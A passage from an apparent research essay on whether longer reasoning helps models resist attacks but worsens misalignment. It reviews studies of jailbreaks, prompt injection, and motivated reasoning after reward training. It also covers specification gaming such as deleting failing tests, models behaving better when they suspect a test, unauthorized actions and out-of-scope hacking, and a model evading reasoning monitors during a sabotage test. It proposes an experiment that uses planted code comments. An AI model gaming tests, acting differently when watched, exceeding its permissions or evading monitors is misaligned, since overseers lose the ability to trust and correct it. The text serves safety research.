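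Some apparent misalignment may be simple error, such as deleting the wrong file because two files have similar names. Longer runs give the agent more chances to make such errors, but they should lower its score about as often as they raise it. The asymmetry argument predicts failures that mostly raise the score, such as deleting failing tests but leaving the passing ones alone.

The trends could also come from how researchers build and score their tests. Researchers often reuse attack prompts that worked on an earlier model, and they may count an attack as successful if any of many attempts works. In misalignment tests, they usually report the share of runs that went wrong. If the failure rate per run falls from 2% to 1%, that share drops by one percentage point, but the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent runs drops by about 23 points. If such differences created the opposite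 trends, the trends should disappear once researchers use the same harmful act and the same scoring for both, whereas they should remain if the asymmetry argument is correct.

Finally, the trends may differ because the studies tested different models. Much of the evidence that reasoning protects against attacks comes from OpenAI's o1 models, while the self-preservation result comes from Claude Sonnet 4. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the most specification gaming in Grok 4 and the least in the Claude models, so a study's result can depend heavily on which models it includes. The asymmetry argument predicts opposite slopes within a single model. If the trends only reflect differences between models, one model's two slopes could just as easily have the same sign.

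### Reasoning that justifies rewarded behaviour

Howe and Carroll (2025) provide direct evidence that rewards can shape what a model argues in its reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, they used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to reason before answering. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests and the others for a particular kind of advice, such as always recommending the safe option over a gamble, or a small immediate payoff over a larger one later.

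They then gave each copy a "constitution", written principles in the prompt that called for the opposite of what training had rewarded. As training progressed, the copies followed the constitution less and did more motivated reasoning, which means arguing for a conclusion they had already reached. One copy justified writing a racist essay by saying it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. Another was supposed to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit but took the immediate payoff, reasoning in part that the user might not need the money in a year.

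The advice experiments are the most informative because neither kind of advice is misaligned in itself. The copy rewarded for caution generated reasons to be cautious when the constitution called for risk, and the copy rewarded for risk did the reverse, so the rationalizing followed the reward. This also counts against the idea that a written rule is enough to make reasoning protective, since every copy had a written rule and increasingly generated arguments for not following it.

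The main set-up made rationalizing easier, though, because Howe and Carroll had the model give its own view of the right answer before it went through the principles. When they told the copies to follow the constitution directly, the copies complied more on average, but in most settings compliance still declined over training. An AI judge scored the reasoning. One of the researchers checked 50 of its scores by hand and was within one point on a five-point scale in 46 cases. Each test set had only about 60 questions, and Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once.

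Howe and Carroll did not vary how long the model reasoned, so their results show that a reward can determine which side the reasoning supports, but not that more reasoning strengthens the effect. Their training was also extreme, since every example rewarded behaviour that the later constitution prohibited. They doubt that a leading developer would train a model this way, and they ask whether a dataset with 5% bad examples would have a similar effect.

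### Amplification by training on the job

A model can also receive rewards while it is in use. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) studied a method meant to improve mathematical reasoning without an answer key in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The model answers each incoming question many times (64 in their experiments). The method takes the most common answer as correct and adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely. Khattar and colleagues mixed jailbreak prompts into the stream of mathematics problems and measured the attack success rate before and after.

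They conclude that the method amplifies whatever the model already tends to do, so that safe models become safer and vulnerable ones more harmful. Their results support the claim about safe models much better than the claim about vulnerable ones. Across five small models and three sets of jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell in 13 of 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and rose in one, from 82% to 94%. In another case, a model that had given harmful answers to 74% of the prompts dropped to 0%, whereas amplification should have made it more harmful.

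Their account of the voting could explain this reversal. The method compares only the ends of the answers. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Suppose 47 of the 64 answers are harmful and all end differently, while the other 17 are refusals with the same ending. The refusals win the vote and earn the reward. On this account, the behaviour that the reward favoured grew, and it wasn't always the most common one.

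The reward could also strengthen harmful behaviour by accident. When Khattar and colleagues added harmless instructions to the stream instead of jailbreaks, all three models they tested became easier to jailbreak, presumably because they learned to comply with requests in general. An attacker can exploit this by putting a harmful request and a mathematics question in the same prompt. Such prompts made a model more harmful even though it had been fairly safe on the test jailbreaks.

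All this is evidence about rewards, not reasoning compute. The method uses extra computation to change the weights while the model is in service, and the change carries over to later users. Longer reasoning doesn't change the weights, and its effects normally end with the task. It might still amplify rewarded behaviour, but these experiments can't establish that.

### Evidence from system cards

The best evidence on all five rival explanations would come from testing one model for both misuse and misalignment at several levels of reasoning effort. The main studies each tested for only one. Zaremba and colleagues varied effort while attacking a model, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied it while giving models opportunities to game a task. Developers test for both when they write a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

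Figures from these reports can be hard to combine because they may have been measured at opposite ends of the effort scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the company runs safety evaluations, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings because most usage happens there. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports its main misalignment rates at maximum effort. The two kinds of result therefore differ in effort level as well as in the type of risk they measure.

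Effort can also affect whether a model realizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of real tasks at either setting, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognized tests as often as Astra mentioned them, its measured rate of misbehavior would fall from about 12% to 10%, and extra reasoning would seem to have made it safer. A model could also mention being evaluated more often because it writes more, so awareness may have risen less than the mentions did.

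Test awareness is central to a dispute about how aligned Astra is. In one evaluation, models attempted very hard hacking exercises with an easier but forbidden target nearby. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that Astra may have behaved well because the set-up looked like a test, and notes that in about half of the runs it reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI's monitor linked that reasoning to the good behaviour in only 3.4% of the runs where Astra behaved well, although a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences it.

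OpenAI has somewhat better evidence from replaying 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' use. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The gap remained after OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. So Astra is probably better behaved, but by a factor of about two in ordinary work, a much smaller gap than in the hacking test.

Comparisons between successive models show that resistance to attacks and good behaviour can change independently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model is somewhat less robust to prompt injection than its predecessor but better on most measures of alignment. Anthropic reports roughly the reverse for Mythos 5.1, which is its most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark but slightly worse than an Opus model on overall misaligned behaviour. OpenAI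 trained GPT-5.6 heavily against prompt injection, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that the model goes beyond what users intend more often than GPT-5.5 did. Astra improved on both resistance to attacks and behaviour.

These differences mostly reflect training, so they aren't evidence for or against the asymmetry argument. But they show that comparing one model's misuse curve with another's misalignment curve would be misleading.

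### With and without a written rule

Astra's system card also contains evidence on written rules. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices with email, sales software and similar tools, and counted unintended outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorized purchases. It ran the tests with and without a policy in the prompt that specified when the model should ask the user for approval.

| Model | Unintended outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
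|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate of unauthorized transactions for each of the GPT-5.6 models. For Sol, the rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra improved little because it rarely failed without the policy. The tasks deliberately included ambiguous instructions and items that were easy to confuse, so some of the unauthorized transactions were probably plain errors. A rule about when to ask for approval would prevent many of those too.

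UK AISI found a larger effect when it gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500.

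UK AISI checked a set of runs that were especially likely to go out of bounds. Astra considered scope in its reasoning in every one, but often went ahead anyway. This fits the idea that a model can use reasoning to apply a rule but not to supply a missing one. It also fits motivated reasoning, in which the model resolves an ambiguity in its own favour. The evidence for both explanations is weaker because the environment was simulated and Astra often suspected this.

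None of these comparisons shows that a written rule changes the effect of extra reasoning. A rule might cut misbehaviour by the same amount at every effort level, which would leave that effect unchanged. Settling this would require an experiment that varies both the effort level and whether the rule is present.

### When an overseer reads the reasoning

The asymmetry argument covers only the attacker and the model, but extra reasoning may also help a monitor, a second model that developers often use to check the first one's reasoning trace for signs of misbehaviour. A longer trace can give the monitor more evidence.

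OpenAI tested this on Astra with a set of evaluations from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. In some, the experimenters change the task, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to tell whether a coding agent was gaming its task. The score reflects both the cases the monitor catches and the innocent cases it correctly clears. Monitors generally did better with longer traces, as Guan and colleagues had also found. Monitors that could read the trace did much better than those that saw only the model's actions.

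Giving a model more reasoning compute can help the people trying to control it, even when it also makes the model misbehave more. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 10% of runs at low effort and the monitor catches half of these, leaving 5% of runs with unnoticed misbehavior. At high effort, the model misbehaves in 15% of runs but the monitor catches 80% of these, leaving only 3%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the developer can step in before the damage is done.

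The benefit depends on the model writing down the relevant reasoning. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at most trace lengths, although the gap narrowed for longer traces. At medium effort, Astra wrote much shorter traces than Sol, some of them nearly empty. It also has more control over what it writes in its traces. When users gave instructions about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This control is harder to maintain in longer traces.

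In one test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a simulated version of OpenAI's systems without being noticed. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning, particularly at lower effort and with step-by-step guidance. Low effort may therefore give an overseer too little reasoning to read. The sensitive monitor that OpenAI built for this test almost always caught the sabotage when it could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

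However, a trace can also lead an overseer to accept a bad action. Howe and Carroll used the original Llama model to monitor the copies they had trained. It sometimes correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the final answer, then approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. This happened more often as training went on. The reasoning misled a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at most 2 of about 60 cases. Howe and Carroll point out that developers usually rely on small, cheap monitors, and that a monitor misled by the reasoning won't pass the case on to a better one.

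Developers may be able to train models to write traces that are more useful to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that monitoring works when training preserves the information a monitor needs, in a form it can use. The researchers deliberately made some models' reasoning less informative, in some cases by training them directly against a monitor. The paper's training method substantially restored monitorability in these models and also improved it in models that had not been degraded. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

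### A crossed experiment

One experiment could separate most of these explanations by keeping the model and the harmful act the same. A coding agent has to fix a bug, and the harmful act is deleting a failing test. The experimenters vary where the pressure comes from, whether a written rule prohibits deleting tests, and whether the agent runs at low or high effort, which gives eight combinations.

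To create outside pressure, the experimenters plant a code comment with an instruction to delete the test. They state in the prompt that a missing test counts as a failure, so the agent gains nothing by obeying. To create inside pressure, they leave out the comment and tell the agent that its score is the share of remaining tests that pass, so deleting the test raises its score. A program checks whether the test is gone in every run, so both conditions are scored the same way.

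The planted comments should be the same at both effort levels. The experimenters should count the tokens used, to confirm that the model reasoned for longer, and limit the number of actions, because higher effort can also lead to more actions. They should also use a separate set of tasks to adjust the strength of the comments and the difficulty of the bugs until the agent deletes tests about equally often in all four low-effort conditions. If attacks worked only 5% of the time at low effort, extra reasoning would have little room to lower that rate.

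For each combination of pressure and rule, let Δ be the deletion rate at high effort minus the rate at low effort. The effect of location is then a difference of differences:

L = (average Δ under inside pressure) − (average Δ under outside pressure)

The effect of the written rule is

W = (average Δ with the rule) − (average Δ without it)

The table gives invented results for high effort, assuming a deletion rate of 30% in every condition at low effort.

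| Pressure | Written rule | If only location matters | If only the rule matters | If both matter | If the rule helps only against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Yes | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Outside | No | 15% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Inside | Yes | 45% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Inside | No | 45% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| **L** | | +30 points | 0 | +15 points | +20 points |
| **W** | | 0 | −15 points | −15 points | −10 points |

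If only location matters, extra reasoning lowers deletions by 15 points under outside pressure and raises them by 15 under inside pressure, so L is 15 − (−15) = 30. The simplest form of the asymmetry argument predicts this result. If only the rule matters, extra reasoning lowers deletions by 15 points wherever there is a rule and has no effect elsewhere, so L is zero. The opposite trends in earlier studies would then be due to their different instructions.

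The evidence so far makes a mixture of the two more likely than either alone. In the "both matter" column, extra reasoning reduces deletions under inside pressure if there is a rule and increases them if there isn't. A researcher who tested only one of these conditions would misjudge how inside pressure works in general.

In the last column, the agent uses extra reasoning to apply the rule to other people's instructions but not to its own plans. This result would strongly support a narrower version of the asymmetry argument, because the rule was equally clear in both cases.

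If L is close to zero with and without the rule, the most likely explanation is that earlier misuse and misalignment tests differed in how researchers built or scored them. To check whether the agent deletes tests by mistake, the experimenters would add runs with neither kind of pressure and count the deletions. They would also count how often it deletes passing tests. An agent that deletes passing tests as often as failing ones is probably careless, and extra reasoning that reduces both kinds of deletion is just making it more careful.

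The experiment would need many runs. With deletion rates near 30%, the standard error of L is about 6.5 points with 100 independent runs in each of the eight combinations, and 3.2 points with 400. Repeated runs on the same bug aren't fully independent, so the runs should cover many bugs. Repeating the experiment on models from several developers would show whether L is usually positive or depends on the model.

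The influence of rewards is harder to isolate. A flawed reward could have made the agent willing to delete tests, so a rise under inside pressure fits both explanations. The training runs on the train puzzles differed only in how strictly a program checked the answers, but they don't resolve this because they tested only inside pressure.

A better test would be to train a copy of the model with rewards for obeying comments planted in code, then run it under outside pressure. The attacker's effort is still fixed, so the asymmetry argument predicts that deletions will fall as the copy reasons for longer. If reasoning amplifies what training rewarded, deletions should rise. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that premise 3 is false of this copy, because its compute is no longer used for defence. But that would mean the reward determines whether extra reasoning helps the defender or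 the attacker, even when the adversary is outside the model.
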